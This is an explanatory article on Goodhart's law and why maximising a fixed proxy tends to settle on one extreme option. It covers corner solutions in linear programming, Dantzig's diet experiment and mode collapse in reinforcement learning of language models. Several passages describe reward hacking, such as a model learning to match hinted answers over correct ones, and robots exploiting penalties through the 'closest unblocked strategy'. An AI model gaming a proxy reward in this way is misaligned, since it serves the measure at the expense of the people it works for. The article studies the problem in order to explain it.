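# How optimising a fixed proxy objective can collapse to one extreme action

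## Objectives, proxies and the choice of one action

Optimisation is the search, among a set of options, for the one that scores highest on some chosen quantity. A delivery firm optimises when it looks for the shortest route between its stops, and so does a software company that trains a chatbot to earn better ratings from its users. The shortest route is more or less what the firm wants, but the ratings are only a proxy for what the company wants, a chatbot that gives good answers. A thorough search on a proxy can end at a single option, sometimes at the limit of what is possible, that outscores all the others but that the people concerned would never have chosen. Economists met this problem in monetary policy in the 1970s, and artificial intelligence researchers now meet it when they train models. It is usually called Goodhart's law.

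### Objectives and proxies

A system's *objective* is the quantity its designers built or trained it to maximise. The *true goal* is what the designers, or the people the system affects, actually want, whether or not anyone can measure it. Ideally the two would be the same. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of artificial agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note that Goodhart's law would not cause problems for a system that directly optimised what people want.

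Designers can rarely build such a system. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) explain in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the true score of an option may take too long to compute, be too hard to write down, or be unknown. In their example, nobody can define a good scientist in numbers, so institutions look at the impact of a scientist's work, and because impact is also hard to measure, they end up counting citations. The citation count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that serves as the objective in place of the true goal.

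Developers of language models take similar steps. In its work on models of the GPT-3 generation, OpenAI wanted to optimise for qualities such as the helpfulness of a response, which a person can judge only by careful checking. The company therefore trained a second model, a reward model, to predict people's preferences, and used its predictions as the objective. These predictions are a proxy for human judgements, which OpenAI concedes can themselves miss what matters.

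Sometimes researchers can compute both the proxy and the true goal. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) does this with multiple-choice questions, some of which come with a hint. The proxy reward gives one point for matching the hinted answer if there is a hint, and for the correct answer if there isn't. The true reward is always for the correct answer. The two rewards are identical on questions without hints, so a model's results on those questions cannot show which reward it has learned to pursue.

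### An invented example

In this invented example, a city's health office has a system that recommends how to respond to an outbreak. The objective is the number of recorded infections avoided, and the true goal is the overall good of the residents. The system's *menu*, the set of options it can consider, has four entries. Both columns are in made-up points on a common scale.

| Option | Proxy score (recorded infections avoided) | True value to residents |
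|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Targeted testing | 40 | 20 |
| Partial closure | 50 | 30 |
| Full closure | 55 | −60 |

The system compares 0, 40, 50 and 55 and picks full closure. It does not use the figure of −60. Residents may lose wages, schooling and hospital appointments. These are omitted features, meaning they matter to the true goal but are not included in the proxy. The system has not malfunctioned, and a faster computer or a more careful search would return the same recommendation.

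The office had decent grounds for choosing this proxy. If it had only ever tried the three milder options, it would have seen the proxy score and the true value rise together, with a correlation of 0.99. Across all four options, including full closure, the correlation is −0.21.

### Goodhart's law

*Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, gives the original wording of Goodhart's law, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on the audit of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

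Strathern's sentence is easier to remember, but Goodhart's is closer to the mechanism because it concerns a relationship between two quantities. In the health office, that relationship is the 0.99 correlation between infections avoided and the good of the residents, which holds over the familiar options but fails at the option the search selects.

Goodhart wrote about an economy in which people react to policy, and reaction is still central in Hennessy and Goodhart (2023). *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* keeps the 1975 wording and applies it to prediction formulas like those lenders use to score borrowers. In its model, people who know the formula alter the data about themselves, at some cost, to get a better prediction. The health office example doesn't depend on such a reaction, because full closure would still score highest if residents behaved exactly as forecast.

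In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, a definition that covers both cases. They divide these effects into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms.

From here on, "collapse" means that a system's choices concentrate on one option, which is how writers on optimisation also use the word. Goodhart used it for the breakdown of a relationship between quantities. A system's choices can collapse even when the proxy and the true goal agree perfectly.

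### Policies and optimisation pressure

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a single outbreak, the health office's policy is four probabilities, one for each option. A strict maximiser puts all the probability on full closure. Many real procedures are less strict, and they differ in *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly a process favours options with higher proxy scores.

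The simplest way to vary the pressure is a method that OpenAI calls best-of-n sampling, which draws n options from an ordinary spread of choices, scores each on the proxy and keeps the one with the highest score. There is no pressure when n is 1, and the pressure increases with n. Suppose that the staff of the invented office, following their habits, would do nothing 40% of the time, test 40% of the time, order a partial closure 19% of the time and order a full closure 1% of the time. Drawing n times from these habits and keeping the top scorer gives the following averages.

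| Draws (n) | Chance of full closure | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 26 | 13 |
| 4 | 4% | 45 | 22 |
| 16 | 15% | 50 | 16 |
| 64 | 47% | 52 | −13 |
| 256 | 92% | 55 | −53 |

The proxy score in the table keeps rising as the number of draws increases. The true value also rises at first, because with few draws, selection mostly rules out doing nothing. It peaks at about five draws and then falls, because full closure is drawn often enough to be chosen regularly. An official who stopped at four draws would conclude that the proxy works, which is true at that number of draws.

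In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) interpret the law as predicting this rise and fall for reinforcement learning, the training of a system by trial and error on a numerical reward. One way they set the optimisation pressure is to add a bonus for keeping choices spread out, with a smaller bonus producing stronger pressure.

OpenAI measures the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In settings such as summarising text, the company could typically use reinforcement learning to move a model about 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence) before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n sampling would need an n of around 60,000 to move it as far. How soon the fall begins depends on how rare the bad high-scoring options are at the start. It begins much sooner in the invented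 office because one in a hundred of the office's ordinary choices is already a disaster.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds agreement that the gap between proxy and goal widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, whether or not the optimiser intends to cheat.

### Single, extreme and harmful

The health office's system settles on a single option, that option is extreme, and it harms the residents. These are separate claims, and small changes to the numbers can make some of them true without the others. A system that selects one drastic measure has not necessarily gone wrong, though people often assume it has.

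Maximising a score selects a single option unless there is an exact tie. The operation, usually written arg max, takes a function from actions to scores and returns the action with the highest score. The size of the lead doesn't affect the choice. Full closure beats partial closure by 5 points, but it would be chosen just as certainly if it led by half a point. Applied to the true-value column, arg max also recommends one option every time, but that option is partial closure, which would give residents no reason to complain.

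An option is extreme if it lies at the boundary of what is possible, for example with some quantity at its minimum or maximum. Full closure is extreme because restrictions can go no further, and doing nothing is extreme at the other end. Whether the highest-scoring option is extreme depends on the scores. If full closure scored 45 instead of 55, perhaps because people shut in together infect one another, the system would choose partial closure, a moderate measure, just as firmly as it chose full closure before.

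Whether a choice is extreme is a separate question from whether it is harmful. Suppose the disease is far deadlier, so that full closure is worth 80 points to residents, but the proxy scores are unchanged. The system still chooses full closure, which is now the right choice. A moderate choice can also be harmful. If full closure has a proxy score of 45 and partial closure is worth −20 to residents, the system picks partial closure and leaves residents worse off than if the office had done nothing. An observer who sees only the recommendation cannot tell whether it is harmful.

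The gap between the proxy and the true goal separates them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines the *proxy gap* as the true reward of an output minus its proxy reward. For the office's four options, in the order of the first table, the gaps are 0, −20, −20 and −115. A gap can be harmless if it is the same everywhere it matters. If the gap for full closure had also been −20, its true value would have been 35, making it the best option. The damage comes from a gap that widens so sharply at the top of the proxy ranking that it reverses the order of the options. The survey calls a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the true order of preference. Here the proxy misorders three of the six possible pairs of options, and all three include full closure.

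Theorists have sorted the possible outcomes by how the true goal fares. El-Mhamdi and Hoang separate over-optimisation that is merely useless from over-optimisation that does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to four outcomes as the proxy goes to its limit:

- **No Goodhart:** the proxy stays informative and the true goal reaches its maximum.
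- **Benign:** the proxy stops being informative at high scores, yet the true goal still reaches its maximum.
- **Weak:** the true goal stays short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** the true goal falls to its minimum.

The original health office's case resembles the strong outcome, because the option with the highest score has the lowest true value of all the available options. The office facing the deadlier disease makes the same recommendation but has no Goodhart problem.

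Experiments by Karwowski and colleagues partly answer how often a proxy turns harmful. They built small artificial worlds (grids, trees and randomly generated environments), drew random pairs of reward functions, treated one of each pair as the true reward, and used blends of the two as proxies. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell once optimisation pressure passed some point. They call the effect common, "albeit not universal".

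That percentage should not be applied to systems in use, because it counts drops of any size and real proxies aren't chosen at random. Designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true goal on the options they already know, as the health office did. A real proxy should therefore do better than a random one on those options. There is much less assurance that it will do so on an option like full closure, which the office had never tried.

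## Why maximising tends to select one option at the edge of what is possible

The health office had to pick one response from a menu of four. Many other decisions are about amounts, such as how much money to give each of several programmes, so a compromise is always available. A system that maximises a score often doesn't choose one. If each extra unit given to a programme adds the same amount to the score, however much the programme already has, the system gives everything to the programme that adds the most per unit, even when another is almost as good.

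### Dividing a budget

Suppose the office has 100 units of money to divide between testing and vaccination, and the objective is still infections avoided. Each unit avoids 3 infections if spent on testing and 2.9 if spent on vaccination. An even split avoids 295 infections. Each unit moved from vaccination to testing avoids another 0.1, no matter how many have already been moved. The best plan therefore gives all 100 units to testing and avoids 300 infections.

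Now suppose new data raise the vaccination figure from 2.9 to 3.1. Each unit moved to vaccination now avoids 0.1 more infections, so all 100 units switch. At exactly 3, every split avoids 300 infections, so all splits score the same. Changes that keep the figure below 3 don't affect the recommendation, so a rise from 0.5 to 2.9 would not have moved any units.

A mistake near the tie lowers the score only slightly. If the real figure is 3.1 and the office believes 2.9, it avoids 300 infections when it could have avoided 310, a loss of about 3%. The mistake can do much more harm to things the score leaves out. For example, the vaccination clinics may also pick up other illnesses. An error of 0.2 in one estimate is then enough to close clinics that would otherwise have received the whole budget.

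### Why the best plan is at a corner

Choosing how to spend the budget is a small example of *linear programming*, which means maximising or minimising a linear score under linear limits. A score is linear if it multiplies each quantity by a fixed rate and adds the results. Linear limits, such as a budget, enclose a flat-sided region of feasible plans. This region is *convex*, meaning that every plan on a straight line between two feasible plans is also feasible. A corner, or *extreme point*, is a feasible plan that is not a mixture of two other feasible plans. The office's region is a triangle whose corners are spending nothing, spending everything on testing and spending everything on vaccination.

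The fundamental theorem of linear programming states that if such a region has corners and the score has a maximum, at least one corner has that maximum score. The lecture notes *LP Formulation and Geometry* explain this with a line through all the plans that share some score. When the line slides towards higher scores without turning, the last place it touches the region is a corner or a whole edge, and an edge has corners at its ends.

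For a bounded region, the algebra takes four steps:

1. Every feasible plan x is a weighted average of corners, x = w₁v₁ + … + wₖvₖ, where the weights are at least zero and add up to 1.
2. Because the score is linear, the score of x is the same weighted average of the corners' scores.
3. An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it, so at least one corner scores as high as x.
4. If x is itself optimal, every corner with a positive weight must also have the top score, because a lower one would pull the average down.

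The fourth step covers ties. A mixture can be optimal only if all the corners in it are optimal too.

Corner solutions also tend to leave most options unused. According to *Solutions of linear programs*, a set of course notes, they have no more non-zero entries than there are constraints. With a single budget limit, one programme gets the whole budget, however many are on the list. A second limit, such as one on nurses' hours, would allow funding for a second programme.

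The switch is sudden because the sides are flat. On a disc, every point on the rim is an extreme point. A linear score still has its maximum on the rim, but a small change in the rates moves the best point only a short way around it.

### Dantzig's diets

In 1947 the mathematician George Dantzig tested his simplex method for solving linear programs on the problem of finding the cheapest adequate diet. The economist George Stigler had already tried the problem with 77 foods and nine nutritional requirements. His best diet cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices and included 285 pounds of dried navy beans. A cheapest diet needs no more than nine of the foods, but a problem of this size can have up to about 460 billion corners. The simplex method moves from corner to corner, lowering the cost as it goes. Nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 person-days to carry it out, and they got the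 cost down to $39.69.

Stigler knew what the calculation left out. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes his remark that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". Professional dieticians' low-cost diets were two or three times as expensive because they also considered the taste, variety and prestige of foods.

Dantzig tried to eat a computed diet, as he recounts in *The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990). In the early 1950s, when he worked at the RAND Corporation, his doctor told him to lose weight. He set a limit of 1,500 calories a day and chose to maximise the feeling of being full, using the weight of the food minus the weight of its water as a proxy. He gave RAND's computer data on more than 500 foods, and it produced a series of diets that were plausible except for one item.

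| Item in the recommended diet | Reason | Dantzig's response |
|---|---|---|
| 500 gallons of vinegar | The data listed vinegar as containing no water | Removed vinegar from the foods |
| 200 bouillon cubes a day | The model had no limit on salt | Set a maximum of three a day |
| Two pounds of bran a day | The model had no limit on bran | Set a maximum for bran |
| Two pounds of blackstrap molasses a day | Molasses apparently resembled bran nutritionally | Abandoned the project |

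Only the vinegar came from a data error. Dantzig tried four of the bouillon cubes in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig traces upper bounds on variables in linear programming to the limit of three cubes. His wife, Anne, eventually put him on a diet she devised using some good ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

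This is a humorous reminiscence from about forty years after the events, so the quantities may not be exact. But the pattern is what we would expect from the corner theorem. Dantzig's fullness score was linear, so the two-hundredth bouillon cube counted as much as the first.

The step from bran to molasses is an example of the "closest unblocked strategy", as AI safety researchers call it. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, describes a robot that loses one point for every turn it takes to reach a flag. Its route runs over a baby, so the designers add a 100-point penalty for running over the baby. The robot then avoids the baby and runs over some vases, which the designers also valued but had not mentioned. When a prohibition or cap removes one corner, the system moves to the best remaining one.

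### Probabilities as quantities

The corner theorem also applies to the choice among the health office's original four responses, because a policy's probabilities are quantities that share a budget of 1. If the office does nothing, tests, partly closes and fully closes with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, its expected score is

0p₁ + 40p₂ + 50p₃ + 55p₄.

The expected score is linear in the probabilities. The possible policies form a tetrahedron, and at each of its four corners the office takes one action with certainty. Shifting one percentage point of probability from partial to full closure always adds 0.05 to the expected score, so the office maximises its expected score by ordering full closure every time.

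*Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) uses the same argument to present the standard case against basing decisions on chance. A driver at an empty crossroads wonders whether to skip the stop sign, given a small risk that a police officer is watching. Flipping a coin has an expected value halfway between those of stopping and skipping, so it can't beat the better option, and it matches that option only when the two are equally good.

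Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, challenges the usual view that flipping a coin is just one of many equally good ways to break a tie, arguing that it can reduce regret. That would be a reason to add regret to the score, but it doesn't change the argument about linear scores.

Icard also describes two situations in which randomising does strictly better. One is a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who learns the player's strategy in advance. Any fixed choice loses, while choosing each move with equal probability breaks even on average. The expected score is no longer linear in the probabilities, because the opponent's reply depends on them. The other is when an agent has limited memory, where Icard shows that being able to randomise can help.

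The argument extends to a system that acts repeatedly in changing situations. Karwowski and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward is linear in these frequencies. The possible frequencies form a flat-sided convex region whose corners come from policies that always take the same action in the same situation, so at least one optimal policy has this form. In their example with two situations and two actions, the best policy for the proxy "snaps" to a different corner once the proxy's distance from the true reward passes a threshold, much as the budget switched from testing to vaccination. They also use this geometry to work out when to stop training early.

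### Diminishing returns

Everything so far has assumed constant returns. Suppose instead that x units spent on testing avoid 3√x infections and y units spent on vaccination avoid 2.9√y, so that each extra unit brings less than the one before. The office should then keep moving money until the last unit spent on each programme brings the same gain:

3 / (2√x) = 2.9 / (2√y), which gives x / y = (3 / 2.9)² ≈ 1.07.

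With 100 units in total, testing gets about 51.7 and vaccination about 48.3. This split avoids 41.7 infections, compared with 30 if all the units go to testing. Raising the vaccination rate to 3.1 now moves only about 3 units from testing to vaccination.

| Returns on x units | Testing / vaccination when the vaccination rate is 2.9 | Testing / vaccination when the vaccination rate is 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
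| Constant (rate × x) | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Increasing (rate × x²) | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Diminishing (rate × √x) | 51.7 / 48.3 | 48.4 / 51.6 |

The difference comes from the second step of the proof. With constant returns, a mixture's score equals the average of its corners' scores. With increasing returns, it is no more than that average, so the conclusion still holds. In the table's example of increasing returns, an even split scores less than half as much as giving everything to testing. With diminishing returns, a mixture can score more than the average, so the proof fails.

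Diminishing returns make a compromise possible but don't guarantee one. For a compromise to be the best choice, the first unit spent on vaccination must bring more than the last unit spent on testing. Square-root returns always meet this condition because they rise infinitely steeply from zero. If the first unit spent on a programme brings little, that programme may still get nothing.

Developers can also build diminishing returns into a policy's objective. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) notes that expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, but that adding a bonus for spread-out choices, or a penalty on KL divergence from a reference policy, makes the objective strongly concave. Each further increase in a favoured action's probability then adds less to the objective.

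### When maximising a proxy is reasonable

A corner can be the best choice even when the score is a proxy. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which two goods, x and y, share a budget of 5. The true value is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only y. The true value and the proxy are both highest when y gets the whole budget, so leaving x out of the proxy does no harm.

Maximising can also be reasonable for a system that is unsure what people want. *When Goodharting is optimal* describes a robot on a row of three squares. Its designers want it to stay on either the left square or the right one. The robot can't find out which, but it gives the left a 50.1% probability. Each turn on the correct square is worth 1 point, so staying on the left earns an expected 0.501 points per turn and staying on the right earns 0.499. Going back and forth earns about 0.25, because the robot spends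 half its turns in the middle. The best policy is therefore to stay on the left forever.

That need not be unfair to someone who wants the robot on the right, even though the right-hand square was almost as probable. If they don't yet know which square will turn out more probable, and both outcomes are equally likely, they should agree to a rule of choosing the more probable one. The rule is as likely to favour them as not, and it wastes no turns in the middle.

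*All I know is Goodhart* makes a more general version of the argument. The true value U is the proxy V plus an error W. If the system knows V and considers every possible W as likely as −W, the expected value of W is zero for every policy, so maximising the expected true value means maximising V. A health office with no idea whether the omitted effects of full closure were good or bad would be right to value full closure at its proxy value of 55.

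People are rarely that ignorant. The office knows that closures cost residents wages and schooling, and it may suspect that pushing the proxy to its maximum would be worse than doing nothing. That suspicion alone rules out symmetrical errors. If the default policy has a higher true value than the proxy-maximising one, then

W(default) − W(maximising) > V(maximising) − V(default) ≥ 0.

The omitted effects must get worse by more than the proxy improves. For the office, full closure raises the proxy by 55 compared with doing nothing, so its omitted effects must be worse than −55. In the invented figures they are −115, so a system that took them into account would no longer recommend full closure. The more a system can raise its proxy, the larger the correction for omitted effects has to be.

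One commenter on the post objects that ruling out one bad policy may not achieve much, because it reveals little about other policies with high proxy scores unless the system also has information about how their errors are related. The office's system might just recommend closing all but one shop. Dantzig had the same difficulty with bran and molasses.

Knowing that values have diminishing returns is more useful, because it applies to every option. Armstrong holds that each further unit of a resource adds less to what people value. *When Goodharting is optimal* argues that this is part of why people fear the results of maximising a proxy. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than a world with both, though a linear score can rate them equally. The post also gives its robot mildly diminishing returns, so that after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log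 n + 1). The best policy then keeps returning to both squares forever, as long as the robot assigns neither a probability of zero.

Having a good compromise available has a similar effect. In another version, the robot can also stay on a square worth 0.7 if the designers want left and 0.5 if they want right. At 50.1% confidence in left, that square earns an expected 0.60 per turn, compared with 0.501 for the left square. The left square wins only if the robot's confidence exceeds 62.5%. A commenter on *When Goodharting is optimal* makes the general point that only strong beliefs justify an extreme policy when the best available trade-offs bulge outwards. When the trade-offs form a straight line or curve inwards, moderate beliefs are enough, and at some level of confidence the best policy jumps from one extreme to the other.

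Neth states, without assuming any particular curve, that a proxy that leaves things out will miss the best outcome if that outcome requires keeping at least one of the omitted things above its minimum. The office with square-root returns meets this condition. If its proxy counted only the infections that testing avoids, testing would get all 100 units and the total would be 30 instead of 41.7.

Designers who build diminishing returns into an objective must still choose how quickly the returns diminish. Another commenter on the robot example warns that the exact shape may be hard to infer, and that a wrong rate can bring back a milder form of the original problem. In the office's budget example, a weak curve gives little protection. If returns grow as x to the power 0.99 instead of as the square root, they still diminish, but the best split is about 97 units for testing and 3 for vaccination.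 If vaccination's rate rises from 2.9 to 3.1, its share jumps to about 96 units.

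## How data and training remove the remaining alternatives

So far the health office has known every option's proxy score exactly, but most systems have to learn the scores. A system that has not yet learned which option scores highest may try several, and a language model early in its training can answer the same question in many ways. This variety means that milder options are sometimes chosen, but it usually shrinks as the system collects data or trains further, even if the objective stays the same.

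### Learning the scores from data

*Posterior sampling*, or Thompson sampling, is a common way to make choices while learning. William Thompson described it in 1933. The system chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, according to its *posterior*, the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses after seeing the data. In practice, the system draws one plausible score for each option from the posterior and picks the option with the highest score.

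Suppose the office uses this method to decide between full closure and partial closure. It doesn't know that their proxy scores are 55 and 50. Each time it tries one of them, it observes the infections avoided plus random noise with a standard deviation of 20, four times the difference between the two scores. It starts with a flat prior, which means that it considers all scores equally plausible before it has any data. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the office has observed each option n times and that its two averages happen to equal the true scores. Its uncertainty about the difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of 20√(2/n), so

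chance of full closure = Φ(5 / (20√(2/n))) ≈ Φ(0.177√n),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations.

| Observations of each option (n) | Chance of full closure | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 52.9 | −21 |
| 25 | 81% | 54.1 | −43 |
| 100 | 96% | 54.8 | −57 |
| 400 | 99.98% | 55.0 | −60 |

Between the first row and the last, learning raises the average proxy score by about 2 points and leaves residents about 39 points worse off. The office has correctly learned that full closure avoids more infections, but its data consist only of infection counts. More counts make the estimate of 55 more precise but provide no information about the −60. The office's early choices varied because it was uncertain about infections, not because it doubted that infections were the right thing to count.

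In a real run, the averages would vary around the true scores, which lowers the chance of full closure after 100 observations of each option from 96% to about 89%. A posterior sampler also collects most of its data on the options it already favours, so it would observe partial closure less and less often. It would still settle on full closure unless the two true scores were exactly equal, in which case both options would stay in use. A smaller lead would only delay this. If full closure led by half a point instead of 5, the office would need 100 times as many observations to reach each percentage in the table.

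If only infections mattered, this would be a good way to behave, because the office would stop using the worse response to outbreaks.

### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning can narrow a system's choices without any explicit estimate of the scores. For a language model, one round of training typically goes like this:

1. The model generates several answers to the same question by sampling from its current probabilities.
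2. A reward model or an automatic checker scores each answer.
3. The training algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored above the average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it.
4. The model samples again, now from the altered probabilities.

An answer that gains probability in step 3 turns up more often in step 4, so it has more chances to gain again. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this effect for the simplest version of the method, where training pushes each option up or down with a strength equal to its current probability multiplied by its *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average.

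In the earlier office example, the staff, whose habits were the starting point for best-of-n sampling, have an average proxy score of 26.

| Option | Current probability | Advantage | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40% | −26 | −10.4 |
| Targeted testing | 40% | +14 | +5.6 |
| Partial closure | 19% | +24 | +4.6 |
| Full closure | 1% | +29 | +0.3 |

At first, training raises the probability of testing the most because the staff try it so often, even though two other options score higher. As doing nothing becomes rarer, the average score rises above 40 and training starts to make testing less likely too. Once partial closure dominates, only full closure still scores above average. Its probability rises slowly from a very low level until full closure becomes the dominant choice.

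That last stage could take a long time. If training stopped early, or if the staff never happened to try full closure, the office would settle on partial closure, which is the best option for residents. This good result would come from a lack of exploration, and more thorough training would remove it.

### The fall in entropy

*Entropy* measures how spread out a system's choices are. It equals −Σ p ln p, summed over the options, and is zero when the system always makes the same choice. The staff's habits have an entropy of about 1.10. The maximum for four options is 1.39, which occurs when all four are equally likely.

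In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked entropy while training 11 language models from four families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. They averaged entropy over tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. They trained the models on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check, using four reinforcement learning algorithms: GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and PRIME. GRPO, which most of the later work also uses, compares each answer with a group of other answers to the same question. By default, the training had no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

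Entropy fell steeply at the start of every run and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. In runs of 2,400 training steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, a third of the way through, the figures were 94% and 93%.

The two curves were so closely related that one formula with two constants fitted them:

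R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on test problems and H is entropy. The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. GRPO, RLOO and PRIME all gave the same curve for the same model. When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) is 1, so accuracy can't rise above b − a. Take invented values of a = 10 and b = 60. Accuracy is about 33% at an entropy of 1, 44% at 0.5 and 50% at zero, and then the model has no entropy left to trade. Using only the first 36 steps of training, Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to models from the Qwen2.5 family and predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

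They argue that entropy falls because the answers a model already favours tend to be the better ones. Raising the probability of a common answer with a high advantage reduces entropy, and raising that of a rare one increases it. In the office, the first increases in the probability of full closure would therefore make the staff's choices more varied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the one model they examined this way, the common answers still tended to have the higher advantages throughout training, so entropy kept falling.

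Cui and colleagues don't consider the formula universal, because researchers using other models or data from outside the current policy have seen different patterns. They also don't consider the ceiling a limit on reinforcement learning in general. When they restrained the updates that lowered entropy most, entropy stayed higher and accuracy in mathematics improved.

### When several answers are equally good

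If one option scores higher than the rest, training can be expected to find it and drop the others, since that is the corner solution. On mathematics problems, however, a checker that awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one creates ties between all the correct solutions. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that expected reward is then the same for a model that always gives one correct solution and a model that spreads its answers over all of them. Maximising expected reward therefore allows collapse to one solution in this case but doesn't require it.

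Sinha and colleagues argue that training collapses to one option even when another earns the same reward, because it multiplies advantage by probability. They tested this on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7, so a random policy would reach the first more often. Early in training with GRPO, the policy reached both destinations. By the end, nearly all of its paths led to the first, even though the objective included an entropy bonus.

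The drift arises because training reinforces a correct answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 50% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers 40% of the time. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.6, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.4. Multiplying that advantage by each answer's probability gives a push of 0.20 for A and 0.04 for B, so A's lead over B grows.

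Sinha and colleagues call this collapse "inevitable", but their equation implies that, for tied answers, how lopsided the result becomes depends on how long training continues while the model still makes mistakes. As wrong answers become rare, the average approaches 1 and the advantages of A and B approach zero, so the drift slows, and it would stop if no wrong answers were left. If only 1% of answers are wrong and A is still five times as common as B, the difference between the two pushes is less than 0.01, down from 0.16.

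Their remedy, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each reward by the share of the group's answers that reached the same outcome. Suppose 10 of 12 sampled answers are A and two are B, each with a reward of 1. After scaling, each A has a reward of 1.2 and each B has a reward of 6, so each outcome totals 12. In theory, training then converges to probabilities proportional to each outcome's original reward.

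An experiment on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems that each have a known list of valid answers, measured what share of each list a trained model could produce.

| Task | Standard GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that match a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions that fit some data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

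The method has to use a small group of samples to estimate how common each outcome is, which is hard when there are very many possible outcomes. It also doesn't suit algorithms that rely on a second, learned model to estimate the value of each situation.

Many developers add a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, partly to keep its range of answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, worked out which policy would be best under such a penalty if training worked perfectly. For any two answers A and B,

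P(A) / P(B) = [P₀(A) / P₀(B)] × exp((R(A) − R(B)) / β),

where P₀ is the starting model's probability, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the answers keep their original proportions, whatever the value of β. Perfect training would therefore leave a rare correct answer as rare relative to a common one as it was before. But even a small difference in reward can have an enormous effect. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two initially equally likely answers more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Such a policy has effectively collapsed, even though the training worked as specified.

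The same formula applies to the office. Its staff start out 19 times as likely to choose partial closure as full closure, and full closure scores 5 points more. The two become equally likely at β = 5 / ln 19, or about 1.7. At β = 1, full closure is about eight times as likely as partial closure.

Real models can't represent every possible policy, and Dymetman argues that this makes collapse worse. In a toy example, a model writes sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last digits match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. But the model chooses the last digit based only on the middle one, so the easiest way to be correct is to repeat a single digit. Training with a fairly weak penalty put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, and training with a weaker one put nearly all the probability on 000.

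Dymetman notes that the same model could have stayed much closer to the ideal spread of correct answers, but the policy he computes for comparison is correct only about 39% of the time. Variety and correctness conflict for a model this limited, so it had to collapse to be correct.

Researchers disagree about the underlying cause. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that standard methods measure KL divergence in a direction that reinforces the first good solution a model finds. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this general view, arguing that for a flexible model the direction matters much less than the rewards, the starting probabilities and the strength of the penalty.

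Narrowing too early can lower the proxy score itself, because the option a system collapses onto may not be the highest-scoring one. Li, Li and colleagues trained models on hard optimisation problems such as route planning, where many solutions are acceptable but few are close to the best. Their diversity-preserving method scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO.

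### What a model loses when entropy falls

A fall in entropy can mean that a model makes fewer mistakes, words its answers more uniformly or has lost some of its ways of solving a problem. Only the last removes a real alternative. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) measured this loss separately in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*. They grouped a model's correct, validly reasoned answers by strategy and calculated the *effective number* of strategies, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over those strategies. Two strategies used equally often count as 2, but if the model uses one of them 90% of the time, they count as about 1.4.

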